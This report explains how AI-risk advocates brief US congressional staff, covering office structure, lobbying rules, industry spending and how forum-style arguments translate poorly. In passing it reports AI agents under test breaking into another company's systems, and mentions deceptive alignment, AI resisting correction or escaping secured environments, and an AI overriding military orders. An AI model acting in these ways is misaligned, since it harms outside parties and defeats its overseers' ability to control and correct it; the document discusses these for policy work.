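# How AI risk advocates communicate with policymakers in Washington, and why arguments made for technical forums can fail there

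## Who makes AI policy in Washington and who tries to persuade them

Since 2023, a growing number of organizations have tried to persuade the United States government that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. Their staff brief members of Congress, draft bills, circulate open letters and, lately, raise money for elections. They most fear superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. They think companies may build it before anyone knows how to control it. They worry that people could then be unable to direct, correct or stop it (loss of control), and that this could kill all humans (extinction risk).

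Many of these advocates learned to argue on online technical forums such as LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum, where people who share a vocabulary debate AI risk at length. The rationalist community around LessWrong values explicit reasoning and open correction. Its members often state a credence, a degree of belief given as a probability, where most people in politics would avoid a number. They use the term "inferential distance" for the number of reasoning steps between what a listener already accepts and the claim being made. Advocates face this problem in Washington, because it takes many steps to get from never having had to ask what a language model is to accepting that AI could cause human extinction.

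The people they hope to convince are policymakers: legislators, legislators' aides, and the executive-branch officials who shape law or regulation.

### Inside a congressional office

Each of the 535 voting members of Congress runs a separate office and staffs it much as the member likes. An advocate rarely meets the member and usually deals with a staffer, an aide in a congressional office or committee. According to the Congressional Research Service's guide *Congressional Staff* (2012), the chief of staff is typically the member's chief policy adviser and also manages the office's people and budget. The legislative director supervises everyone who works on legislation. Legislative assistants each cover a set of issues, follow the bills on them, meet outside groups and recommend positions. Legislative correspondents draft replies to constituents and often cover a few issues too. Most House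 offices have one or two correspondents and senators have three to five, according to the encyclopedia article *Congressional staff*.

Staffers' job titles are only a rough guide to their duties and influence. The Congressional Research Service quotes an old Senate handbook as saying that people "with the same job title perform vastly different duties." *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a LessWrong dialogue between Orpheus and hath, describes 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus held with staffers in May and June 2023 while working with the Center for AI Safety. Most were with legislative assistants and correspondents, and a few were with legislative directors. Orpheus adds that in some offices an intern or fellow has real influence because the member trusts that person as the expert on a subject.

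A legislative assistant usually cannot commit the member to anything. The assistant relays the argument to a legislative director or chief of staff who never met the advocate, so it has to work when someone else explains it. It also competes with other issues for the assistant's attention. House offices are about a third the size of Senate offices, and one House aide may cover foreign affairs, finance, energy and technology at once.

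### Committees, and where a bill can die

Most detailed work on legislation happens in committees. The House has 20 permanent committees and the Senate has 16, all chaired by members of the majority party. The chair sets the agenda, hires much of the staff and decides which bills get a hearing and a vote, so a chair can stop most bills by ignoring them. Committee staff specialize and tend to be more senior than the aides in members' own offices, and they usually take the lead on a bill's details.

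Several congressional committees share responsibility for AI. Senate Commerce, House Energy and Commerce, and House Science handle most civilian AI policy. The two Armed Services committees handle military AI, while Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs handle export controls on advanced chips. The Appropriations committees decide each year how much money an agency gets, regardless of how much another committee has authorized it to spend.

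A new bill goes first to a committee (in the House, often to several), and most bills end there without a vote. A bill that gets through committee still needs floor time, which the majority's leaders control. In the Senate, a single member can delay a bill with a "hold," and most legislation needs 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Then the other chamber has to pass the same text and the president has to sign it. Only a few in every hundred bills become law. Sponsors therefore often try to add a proposal to a bill that Congress can hardly avoid passing. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, for example, became law as part of the annual defense bill.

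A proposal has worse odds if it is outside the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support without seeming extreme, but being inside it guarantees very little. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an investigation by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), cites a count of at least 99 AI bills introduced in the Congress that began in 2025.

### What agencies can do without Congress

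Executive agencies can apply many of their existing statutory powers to AI companies without a new law. The Commerce Department controls chip exports, and its National Institute of Standards and Technology writes voluntary standards and tests advanced models by agreement with their developers. Any department can set conditions in its contracts. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, has sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents and privacy, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

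An agency generally cannot impose duties that no statute provides for, and the next president can reverse much of what it does. The same limit affects preemption, in which a federal rule overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, describes President Trump's 2025 executive order as an attempt to bar states from regulating AI. But an executive order cannot by itself cancel a state statute, so supporters of preemption still need Congress to act.

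Companies therefore lobby both Congress and the executive branch. Anthropic's lobbyists met lawmakers in both chambers and officials from the White House and Commerce Department in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

### How staffers learn about AI

In 2023 the staffers Orpheus met asked what a large language model is and how many companies build the most advanced ones. Many were eager to hear from anyone who would answer. Congress has its own researchers, and think tanks supply papers and briefings. Fellowship programs such as TechCongress and the Horizon Institute for Public Service place people with technical or policy training in congressional offices, where they work as part of the staff. Horizon has drawn criticism for these placements because its main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy,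 also pays for much AI safety work.

Companies also teach lawmakers and staffers how AI works. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* describes industry lobbyists doing this with slides and briefing papers. An office without its own expert may get its first explanation of AI from a company with a stake in how the office understands it.

Universities offer longer courses. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three days of classes for staffers in August 2026, with sessions on data, chips, health care, robotics, energy, national security and law. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke at one of the dinners. One of the fifteen numbered sessions was an hour on "safe and robust AI", and others covered governance and AI agents. No session title mentioned extinction or loss of control. A staffer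 could learn a lot about AI from such a course and still find an advocate's main claim unfamiliar.

### What a charity may ask for

US tax law distinguishes educating policymakers from lobbying them, which affects what many advocates say in meetings. Donors can deduct gifts to a charity organized under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, but the charity may not support or oppose candidates, and lobbying may not form a "substantial part" of its activities. A charity that wants a clearer rule can instead choose a limit based on its annual charitable budget. This allows it to spend up to 20 percent of the first $500,000 on lobbying and smaller shares of the rest, with a ceiling of $1 million a year.

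Under that scale, a charity lobbies directly when it communicates with a legislator, a staffer or another official involved in making legislation, refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. Specific legislation includes a concrete proposal that nobody has introduced yet. Urging the public to contact legislators about such legislation is grassroots lobbying, which has a tighter limit.

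A charity's researcher can explain to a staffer how an AI system might escape human control, and that counts as education, but adding "please cosponsor this bill" makes it lobbying. The charity can still publish analysis that reaches a conclusion about a bill, provided it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to judge for themselves. It can also answer a committee's written request for advice without that counting as lobbying. Comments to an agency on a proposed regulation do not count either, because a regulation is not legislation. Groups that want to lobby freely set up a 501(c)(4) organization, which has no cap on lobbying but cannot offer donors the charitable tax deduction, and some groups run both kinds of organization.

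The rule affects what advocates call the ask, the specific action they request, such as cosponsoring a bill or signing a statement. An advocate who leaves a meeting without making an ask may have been vague or may have been staying within the charity's limits.

### The advocates

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, is best known for a one-sentence 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Tanglis and O'Grady note that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed it. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months.

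The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000, spent most of its history on technical research into controlling advanced AI and now campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. ControlAI also wants a global prohibition, and it declines to support measures that it thinks don't reduce the risk of extinction, such as moratoriums on data centers. It says it has briefed more than 100 people in Congress since mid-2025, counting members and staff together.

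Other groups work on a wider range of harms. Americans for Responsible Innovation, led by former congressman Brad Carson, lobbies on both present-day and catastrophic problems. Encode began in 2020 as a student movement and works in state capitals as well as Washington. The Center for AI Policy took its own model bill to congressional offices before it closed in 2025.

Public First is a political network that backs candidates who favor stricter AI rules. Arab 48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026), citing an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the network has support from people connected with Anthropic. Its main rival, Leading the Future, wants lighter regulation and has backing from an OpenAI executive and investors in OpenAI.

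### The industry's side

Far more people lobby on AI for companies than for all these groups together. Tanglis and O'Grady found that 3,570 people, 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, reported working on AI at least once in 2025, up from 11 percent in 2022. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce alone had 91 of them, Microsoft 63 and Meta 55. Counting each lobbyist once per client, Tanglis and O'Grady found that corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the total. Unions, universities and advocacy organizations of every kind made up the rest. These lobbyists also work on other subjects, and the count includes lobbying on self-driving vehicles and data centers, so it is a better measure of how widely interest in AI has spread than of how many people argue about AI safety.

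Lobbying spending is harder to measure. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* put lobbying firms' income from AI-related work at almost $130 million in 2025. That figure excludes companies' in-house lobbyists and includes fees from filings that also cover other issues. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reports that 11 technology companies and their trade associations spent a combined $20 million in the first quarter of 2026. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists at six of the largest technology and AI firms in that quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company.

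Spending by the firms closest to advanced AI is smaller but rising fast. POGO calculated that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier. Infobae added up the three companies' own filings and got $5.79 million. It attributes the difference to accounting, since Nvidia reports under a tax-code definition of lobbying and the other two use the definition in the lobbying disclosure law. The different definitions are a good reason not to rank the three companies against each other, but they do not obviously explain why the same filings yield two totals.

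The companies do not all want the same thing. POGO reports that some favor more oversight. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation," but Anthropic's support for Public First is hard to reconcile with that. The subjects in the companies' filings are often narrow. According to Infobae, Anthropic's include chip export controls and household electricity costs, and OpenAI's include a request for antitrust protection when competitors share information.

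Lawmakers and lobbyists told ABC News that the industry's education campaign had worked, and cited the lack of progress on bills to regulate AI. This is weak evidence, because Congress passes few bills on any subject and many of the AI bills would have failed anyway. But because of the lobbying, a staffer who hears an advocate's warning can easily find someone to dispute it.

### Three views on how to speak

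Advocates disagree about how to use a short meeting. Some think they should say plainly that superintelligence could kill everyone, say how likely they think that is, and ask for a response proportionate to the danger. Orpheus calls this "high-directness advocacy," which means trying to convey what one actually believes rather than what the listener will find most persuasive.

Other advocates would start from what the office already cares about. They pay most attention to the frame, the aspect of an issue that a message puts first. They might open with national security for a member of an Armed Services committee, or with child safety for a member who has a bill on it, and may raise extinction later in the conversation or at another meeting. They also choose the messenger, the person or organization a claim comes from, to suit the listener, since a retired general might persuade someone a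 young researcher could not.

Other advocates think both camps overrate wording. They argue that offices respond to voters, donors and people they have known for years, so a movement without these will lose however well it makes its case and should build political power first. Field experiments, which randomly assign real legislators or their offices to receive a message or not, can test some of this. But they can compare two wordings of a letter much more easily than they can measure the effect of ten years of relationships.

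## How technical forums argue and how congressional offices listen

Advocates disagree about how to use a short meeting partly because many of them learned to argue on technical forums, where readers reward habits that can confuse or bore a staffer. Those habits exist for good reasons, and some are useful in a congressional office too.

### What forum writers expect of each other

LessWrong's lead moderator wrote the *New User's Guide to LessWrong* (2023) as interest in AI brought in many new users. It describes a forum for people who want to work out what is true rather than win arguments and who don't mind reading a lot, and most of the site's norms follow from this.

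Forum members express beliefs as credences, or numerical probabilities. They would say that they give something a 1 percent chance or less rather than call it "extremely unlikely". "Unlikely" can mean 30 percent to one reader and 2 percent to another, so two people can use the word without noticing that they disagree. Numbers also let readers check a writer's record. If the writer's credences are good, about one in ten of the things called 10 percent likely should happen.

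Posts often open with an "epistemic status", a note on how sure the author is and why. *Epistemic status* (2022), an explainer on the EA Forum, suggests that authors list their qualifications, their possible biases and the hours they spent. These details help prevent a group from becoming confident without good reason. Suppose Ann believes something, Bob believes it because Ann does, and Carla believes it because both of them do. If Ann and Bob then treat Carla's agreement as new evidence, they become more confident even though all three are relying on what Ann knew at the start. Writers often use the note for jokes, and one of the explainer's examples reads "Divine revelation." A LessWrong user complains in *Feature idea epistemic status* that most of these notes are worth ignoring.

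Forum writers also assume a lot of background. Between 2006 and 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, wrote the Sequences, about 700 posts on reasoning. The moderator expects newcomers to pick up ideas from them and to build on earlier arguments. Writers can then reach conclusions that take many steps without starting from the beginning each time.

Invented vocabulary saves time in the same way. Sabien observes in *Basics of Rationalist Discourse* that people who understand a complex topic well can often refer to it in shorthand. The phrase "instrumental convergence", for example, saves a writer a paragraph explaining the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things along the way, such as staying switched on and gaining resources.

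Forum members are supposed to volunteer the weak points of their own case, and the moderator promises newcomers applause for saying "oops." Bensinger's *Elements of Rationalist Discourse* (2023) includes a rule against treating arguments like soldiers, which means defending every argument on one's own side because conceding one would help the enemy. Bensinger wants people to look for cruxes, the points on which their conclusion depends. He also advises writers to inform readers and let them decide, rather than pressure them into doing things.

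Finally, readers are supposed to judge a claim apart from its speaker. Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising statement about rocks. A listener who hears only the two statements should trust the geologist more. But once the listener fully understands the argument for a statement, knowing who made the statement adds very little. LessWrong doesn't follow this rule perfectly. Some users' votes count for more than others', and established writers can use openings that moderators discourage in newcomers.

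### What an office can use

Kiri Wagstaff worked on machine learning at NASA for two decades and then advised Senator Mark Kelly on AI in 2023 and 2024. In *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (2026), she describes Congress as "hungry for technical expertise." Her job included analyzing AI bills, developing new ones, finding partners in both parties and hearing what constituents, companies and agencies wanted. She advises scientists to write a one-page brief and, ideally, deliver it in person.

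Orpheus learned the value of a one-page summary while meeting congressional staffers in 2023. Halfway through the meetings, Orpheus started bringing a printed page that introduced the Center for AI Safety and summarized the policy ideas. At the time, Orpheus was also helping to write a response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that had asked for comments on AI accountability. The response ran to more than 20 pages, and Orpheus later wished it had been much shorter. A staffer can read one page between meetings and pass it to the legislative director. If a document is 20 pages long, the staffer has to summarize it and may leave out the most important part.

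Many staffers also asked Orpheus for draft legislation. The response proposed a licensing regime for advanced AI, and they wanted to read it as a short bill. Orpheus had none and came to think offices take people with draft text more seriously. Drafting makes an advocate settle questions an essay can leave open, such as which companies need a license, which agency issues it and what happens to a company that trains a model without one. A staffer can then check the text against existing law and find out who would object.

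Wagstaff's slides include a good example of text that makes clear who has to do what. The Consumers LEARN AI Act directs the Secretary of Commerce to develop a national strategy on consumers' understanding of AI and to run a public campaign. Kelly, a Democrat, introduced it with the Republican Mike Rounds in July 2024, and a House version followed in September. Despite its clear text, modest subject and support from both parties, the bill didn't pass, and in May 2025 its sponsors tried again after combining it with another AI education bill.

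An advocate who brings a bill should know which parts of it are essential. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026), Leticia García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with the UK Parliament, compares a proposal to a building. She advises protecting the parts that hold it up and not losing the permit over a windowsill. This can be hard for people used to technical forums, where every design choice is worth debating on its merits.

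Her advice comes from a different legislature, where she gave 126 of her 140 introductory briefings to parliamentarians in person. US advocates mostly meet staffers instead. ControlAI has since taken its campaign to Congress, but her accounts are best read as experience of similar work elsewhere.

Congressional staff also want to know who supports a claim, why voters or the country should care, and what the member could say about it in public. Advocates who argue as they would on a forum tend to leave these questions unanswered, and their arguments can fail in at least six ways.

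### Too many steps at once

*Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a biologist who defends evolution as the simplest explanation. This works on a physicist, who has learned to prize simple explanations, but someone without that training finds the point only mildly interesting and wonders why the biologist treats it as decisive. Speakers look crazy or arrogant when they make a claim they haven't yet supported, or put more weight on an argument than the listener thinks it can bear. Yudkowsky traces the problem to our ancestors' lives in small bands, where everyone shared the same background knowledge. That evolutionary story is speculative, but his advice to start an explanation from something the listener already accepts doesn't depend on it.

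In Congress, that starting point can be very basic. García Martínez quotes Mass_Driver, a pseudonymous US advocate. In February 2025, Mass_Driver met a representative who didn't know that people can't simply look inside a language model and see how it works. Two months later, the director of a district office asked Mass_Driver for material explaining what a data center is. Before hearing about AI systems that resist shutdown, these listeners need to learn that developers train such systems on data rather than writing out their behavior line by line, so a system can do things that nobody programmed.

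Sometimes the obstacle is a belief the listener already holds. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, recalls a parliamentarian who was sure that a company's board would stop any project with unacceptable risks. Explaining more about AI wouldn't have helped. She suggests asking, for example, whether boards always work perfectly. Others assume that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers, and she tries to clear that up before it derails the conversation.

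Advocates don't have time in a meeting to fill every gap in an argument. The *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, which Alon Torres publishes for citizens who meet legislators, allots seven minutes of a 30-minute meeting to key concepts. In that time, an advocate does better to explain a claim that needs two steps than to rush through one that needs ten.

### A number that sounds like doubt, or like false precision

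Suppose an advocate argues in five steps that AI will lead to catastrophe, and gives each step an 80 percent chance if the earlier ones hold. Multiplying these gives about a 33 percent chance of catastrophe. Readers on a technical forum would find that alarming, but a congressional staffer may conclude that the advocate thinks catastrophe probably won't happen. Most people who lobby an office sound certain, so a visitor who volunteers a number below 50 percent can seem to be admitting that the case is weak.

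A staffer can also object that the number is too exact. Engineers can estimate how often a type of aircraft crashes by counting flights and crashes. Nobody can do this for extinction caused by AI, so "33 percent" is a judgment, and another informed person might say 2 percent or 70 percent. If a staffer asks where the number comes from and the advocate has no good answer, the staffer may start to doubt the advocate's other claims.

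Torres's cheat sheet suggests saying that if a plane had a 10 percent chance of crashing, you wouldn't fly. The analogy deals with the first problem, because it shows why people act on risks that probably won't come true, but it makes the second worse by comparing a judgment with a crash rate. The sheet also says that experts put the risk between 10 and 50 percent and that "even the floor is 10%." That is false, since some prominent AI researchers put the risk close to zero, and a staffer who has met one of them will know it.

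There is little evidence on how offices react to stated uncertainty. García Martínez thinks advocates should be open about how certain they are, because lawmakers constantly meet people who sound sure of themselves. If she is right, advocates can safely admit uncertainty but should probably not start with a bare percentage.

### A problem with nothing to do about it

A UK parliamentarian once stopped García Martínez halfway through an explanation to ask what they could do, saying, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." García Martínez now mentions possible next steps much earlier in a conversation.

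Many of the staffers Orpheus met seemed sincerely worried about extinction and were glad that someone was working on it, but they had no plans to work on it themselves and didn't expect their member to. A forum writer succeeds by changing a reader's mind, but a staffer who has been persuaded still has about a hundred other priorities, most of which require doing something by a certain date. Worry about extinction comes with no bill number or deadline, so the staffer does nothing about it.

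Bensinger's advice to inform people and let them decide makes this more likely. The advice suits readers who can choose what to work on, but a legislative assistant has no time to develop a policy and would usually rather hear a proposal, even one they turn down.

Advocates also have to ask for something the member can do. Torres's cheat sheet lists three requests: request a briefing, prohibit superintelligence using existing national security powers, and negotiate an international treaty. A member can request a briefing this week, but the other two depend on the executive branch and, for the treaty, on other governments. An advocate who wants a treaty can say so, but should also request something the member can do now.

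### An unknown speaker with everything to prove

García Martínez compares two ways to open a briefing. In one, the advocate says "AI poses an extinction risk." The listener asks how, and the advocate has to prove it to someone who has no particular reason to trust a person from a campaign group. Talk of AI escaping its developers' control can also sound abrupt, because nothing has prepared the listener for it.

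In the other, she quotes the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction and says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies signed it. She hands over the list of signatories, briefly explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are, and points out Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Some parliamentarians notice Bill Gates unprompted. She tells them that she was also surprised when she saw who had signed, and wondered what was worrying these people. This leads naturally into her explanation, which the listener now wants to hear.

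A staffer with half an hour can't fully understand the arguments about whether people will be able to control superintelligence, so it is reasonable for the staffer to ask who else believes an advocate's claim. Asking this goes against the forum's rule about judging claims apart from speakers, but it fits Yudkowsky's reasoning that authority stops mattering only when the listener fully understands the argument.

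The second opening has limits. Some parliamentarians reply that technology executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. García Martínez answers that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees were willing to give up valuable shares to warn the public. Opponents can also cite respected scientists who disagree. The statement is one sentence about priorities and contains no probability estimate or endorsement of a bill. Several of its best-known signatories run the companies that ControlAI wants to stop. Advocates can use the statement to show that the question is serious, but they have to argue for the policy separately.

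A college student who has talked to some congressional staffers argues that credibility matters more than anything else in Washington. Offices hear all day from people with grievances, conspiracy theories and hidden motives, so staff wait until someone they trust vouches for an issue before spending the member's time on it. The student admits to being no expert, and a few conversations can't establish how Congress works. In the student's main example, the 2025 fight over state AI laws, the argument mattered too, because a legal analysis of the proposed text helped change a senator's mind, though it came from people the senator had reason to believe.

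### Appeals to humanity

Forum writers often ask what would be best for humanity, or for everyone who might live in the future. A member of Congress answers to the voters of one state or district. Few of those voters will notice a policy that slightly lowers a risk to eight billion people, but they will notice if a data center project goes elsewhere. Officials in the executive branch also tend to judge an international agreement by what it does for the United States. A visitor who talks only about benefits to the world gives members and officials few arguments they can use, and a visitor from a foreign organization may make them wonder whose interests are at stake.

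The worries that members raise themselves usually seem to start with people they know or represent. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article that Representative Dave Min's office posted, describes a House subcommittee's roundtable in April 2026. James Walkinshaw, whose Virginia district is home to many federal workers, worried that they were putting sensitive government data into chatbots. William Timmons of South Carolina asked about pornographic images that use a real person's likeness. John McGuire, a former Navy SEAL, feared that an AI system might stop US forces from taking lethal action because it judged the action immoral. The article also reports fears of "destruction," so members can raise the largest risks without prompting.

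Loss of control can fit this pattern. In 2026 Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about an attack on the AI company Hugging Face that began with an OpenAI test. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, Hawley wrote that "the American people deserve to know" what happened in this and other cases of "AI models going rogue." Most forum writers would recognize the concern but would rarely say that Americans are owed an explanation.

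García Martínez brings polls and recent newspaper articles to show that voters care, and parliamentarians often ask to keep the articles. Advocates can focus on an office's own voters without misrepresenting their views, since anything that threatens all humans also threatens voters in Ohio, but they have to mention those voters explicitly.

### An argument nobody can repeat

A parliamentarian who backs a campaign has to explain why to colleagues, journalists and constituents. García Martínez notes that nobody can answer them with "It was a compelling pitch from nice people." A dense argument can persuade a parliamentarian during a meeting, but one who has forgotten it by the next morning will avoid the subject. The problem is probably worse in Congress, where a staffer hears the argument first and has to repeat it to the member.

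She likes the line "AI is grown, not built." It means that developers set up a training process and feed it data, but don't write the abilities that emerge into the code. The line leaves out how much developers do control, including the data, the design and the behavior that training rewards. An advocate should be ready to add this if asked.

Members can also come up with good lines. According to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi told a House hearing that whether AI is American or Chinese, "it should not be released until we know it's safe." A voter can understand this at once, and it addresses China before anyone raises it. But it leaves out dangers that arise inside a company before release, which many advocates consider the worst.

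A memorable line can hurt the person who repeats it if it is wrong. Torres's sheet includes the line "A restaurant owner has more legal obligations than an AI developer." But AI companies have to obey employment, privacy, contract and consumer protection law, and Wagstaff lists a 2025 California law aimed at developers of the most advanced models. A member who used the line at a hearing could face an embarrassing reply. Wagstaff's version, that the country has "almost no federal AI regulation (so far)," is nearly as easy to remember and much easier to defend.

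García Martínez gives another reason to avoid arguments that others can't repeat. If an advocate tells one party something that would annoy the other, the two will eventually compare what they were told. A message that works only in private can't spread, and the advocate loses the trust of everyone who finds out about it.

### One paragraph, rewritten

Both of the following passages are constructed for this example. In the first, an imaginary forum writer discusses loss of control:

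> Epistemic status: fairly confident in the overall picture, much less in the numbers. I'd put about 15% (90% interval: 3–40%) on an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2045. Most of that comes from worlds where labs use RL to train long-horizon agents before anyone can reliably detect deceptive alignment. Instrumental convergence suggests that many such agents would resist correction, though I'm unsure how well the argument carries over from idealized agents to trained networks. My main crux is whether oversight scales with capability. If it does, I'd drop to about 4%. The Hugging Face incident updates me a little, but it happened in a cyber evaluation, where the task already called for hacking. I don't have a strong view on policy. I welcome pushback.

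This is a good forum post because the author states a credence and a range, identifies the weakest step and says what would change the estimate. But the jargon would probably make a staffer give up by the third sentence. "RL" is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for success at a task. "Long-horizon agents" are systems that pursue a goal over many steps, and "deceptive alignment" means that a system behaves well during training while having other goals. The post also includes no action for the staffer to take.

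Here is the same concern as the opening of a meeting with a House staffer, after introductions, in 150 words:

> Thanks for seeing me. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another American company's computers. Nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI and its competitors are building much more capable systems, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that people can control them. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. Experts disagree about how likely extinction is. I think it probably won't happen, but the chance is far too high to ignore. The Commerce Department tests these systems. Would the congresswoman write to request a briefing on whether the newest ones can get around human control? Businesses in her district already rely on AI systems, and their owners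 will want to know what she finds out. I've brought a one-page draft of the letter.

The staffer can look up the event and describe it to the member in one sentence. The company heads lend the claim some authority, so the advocate doesn't have to prove it alone. A single office can send a letter without waiting for a committee. A charity can request a briefing without lobbying, because the request doesn't concern specific legislation. The opening also mentions extinction in plain words, which some advocates would leave until later.

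The rewrite has lost some accuracy, most seriously in its first lines. "Nobody had told them to attack it" is true, but it leaves out that the agents were taking part in a test of their hacking ability. A staffer who found this out later would feel misled. Saying "AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills" adds three words and fixes the problem.

The number is gone too. "Probably won't happen" fairly describes a credence of 15 percent, and if the staffer asks for the figure, a good answer would be "about 15 percent, but that's a judgment, and I could see it being 3 or 40." The author's crux is also missing. The advocate can raise it when the staffer asks why experts disagree, because part of the answer is that some of them expect human oversight to keep up as AI systems improve. The advocate should also avoid implying that the company heads support the letter, since they signed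 only the sentence about extinction.

The ask took more than rewording, because the forum author had no strong view on policy. Somebody had to find out which department tests these systems, decide that a briefing was worth requesting, and draft the letter. That probably takes longer than editing the other sentences.

*AI Safety Briefing* (Torres, 2026) is a handout for congressional offices, made with resources from ControlAI and PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. It opens with a section headed "Bottom line," defines superintelligence in plain words and gives a 10 to 25 percent chance of civilizational catastrophe, an estimate it attributes to Anthropic's chief executive. This suits a busy reader, but the same paragraph also covers the goals of every major AI company, the limits of current science, escapes from secured environments, deception, biological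 weapons and the lack of federal rules. It closes with a call for Congress to act now but doesn't name an action, so a staffer could agree with all of it and still not know what to write in a memo.

### Forum habits worth keeping

García Martínez distinguishes competence from confidence. Parliament is full of people trying to influence lawmakers, so sounding sure is easy and often arouses suspicion. She would rather work with someone who says when a question is outside their expertise, is open about how certain they are, and clearly knows their own subject in detail. People from forums have practiced the first two for years. Orpheus similarly asks whether would-be advocates can recognize what they don't know and hedge when they should.

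Admitting uncertainty works best in answer to a question. If a staffer asks how export controls on chips work and the advocate doesn't know, saying "I don't know, but I'll find out by tomorrow" also gives the advocate a reason to write again. Opening with five caveats would only use up meeting time.

The disclosures in an epistemic status are also useful when put in plain English. Staffers want to know who pays a visitor and what the visitor stands to gain. An advocate who says "a foundation that also funds AI safety research pays my salary" has answered that before anyone becomes suspicious. Searching for cruxes also helps, because it means asking what the other person believes and listening to the answer. García Martínez recommends asking such questions when a listener says "That won't happen" without explaining why.

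Correcting errors may matter even more in a congressional office than on a forum. A forum writer can edit a post and readers will see the change, but a staffer can't easily take back a wrong claim after passing it to the member, who may already have used it in public. Torres's cheat sheet, for example, describes García Martínez's 140 briefings as "congressional" when all of them were in the UK. If an advocate repeated that error to a staffer, a two-line email the same afternoon would limit the damage.

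## The case for stating the danger plainly

Some advocates would avoid mentioning extinction in a first meeting with a House staffer. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks this kind of caution does harm. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he urges people to say what they believe about AI "loudly and often," perhaps especially if they work in policy.

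### Taking cues from the speaker

A staffer who has never heard of superintelligence can't easily judge whether it might kill everyone, but can quickly tell if a visitor is embarrassed to say that it might. Soares thinks listeners rely heavily on such cues. An advocate who apologizes for sounding like science fiction and then changes the subject invites the listener to dismiss the belief. The listener is more likely to take the danger seriously if the advocate describes it as a serious problem that many experts recognize.

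One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* agreed that advocates shouldn't seem ashamed, but thought it a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the listener doesn't find it so. The listener may wonder whether the advocate thinks they are stupid or doesn't know how many people disagree, and may feel less free to ask why anyone would believe such a thing. The commenter tries to signal which claims are easier to accept. For example, "AI is a huge deal" needs less argument than the claim that an AI system might want to take our resources.

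Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to condescend, or to call something obvious that they don't find obvious. He was thinking of people who have argued for years about whether the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent or more than 90. When an official asks them how bad things look, they describe their uncertainty between those numbers. The official takes this as hesitation, although the speaker is quite sure that the companies are behaving recklessly. Soares's critic doubted that this happens much, and guessed that advocates sound unsure mainly because they fear their real view is unpalatable, which, if true, is the problem Soares was trying to fix.

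Soares would also ask people who dismiss the danger what they know that Nobel laureates, the heads of AI companies and the field's most cited researchers don't. García Martínez cites the same people more gently, to make listeners curious.

His question works only if experts agree about as much as it implies. Soares wrote in the comments that hardly anyone who has studied the subject thinks the danger is "really small," and readers objected. One recalled that Quintin Pope, a critic of Eliezer Yudkowsky's arguments, had put the chance of doom at around 1 percent. Another had met educated skeptics who put it at 1 percent or lower. Soares answered that he had said "most anyone" to allow for exceptions. He also complained that people in Washington often mistake the view of Yann LeCun, an eminent AI researcher who dismisses the danger, for the scientific consensus. He is right that it isn't, but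 a staffer who has heard of LeCun can still answer Soares's question by naming him, and the two sides then argue over whose experts are more prominent.

### Talking about something else

Some advocates fear superintelligence but talk to officials about bioweapons, deepfakes or lost jobs, because these seem easier to accept. Soares and Yudkowsky argue against this approach on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares gives four reasons in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*

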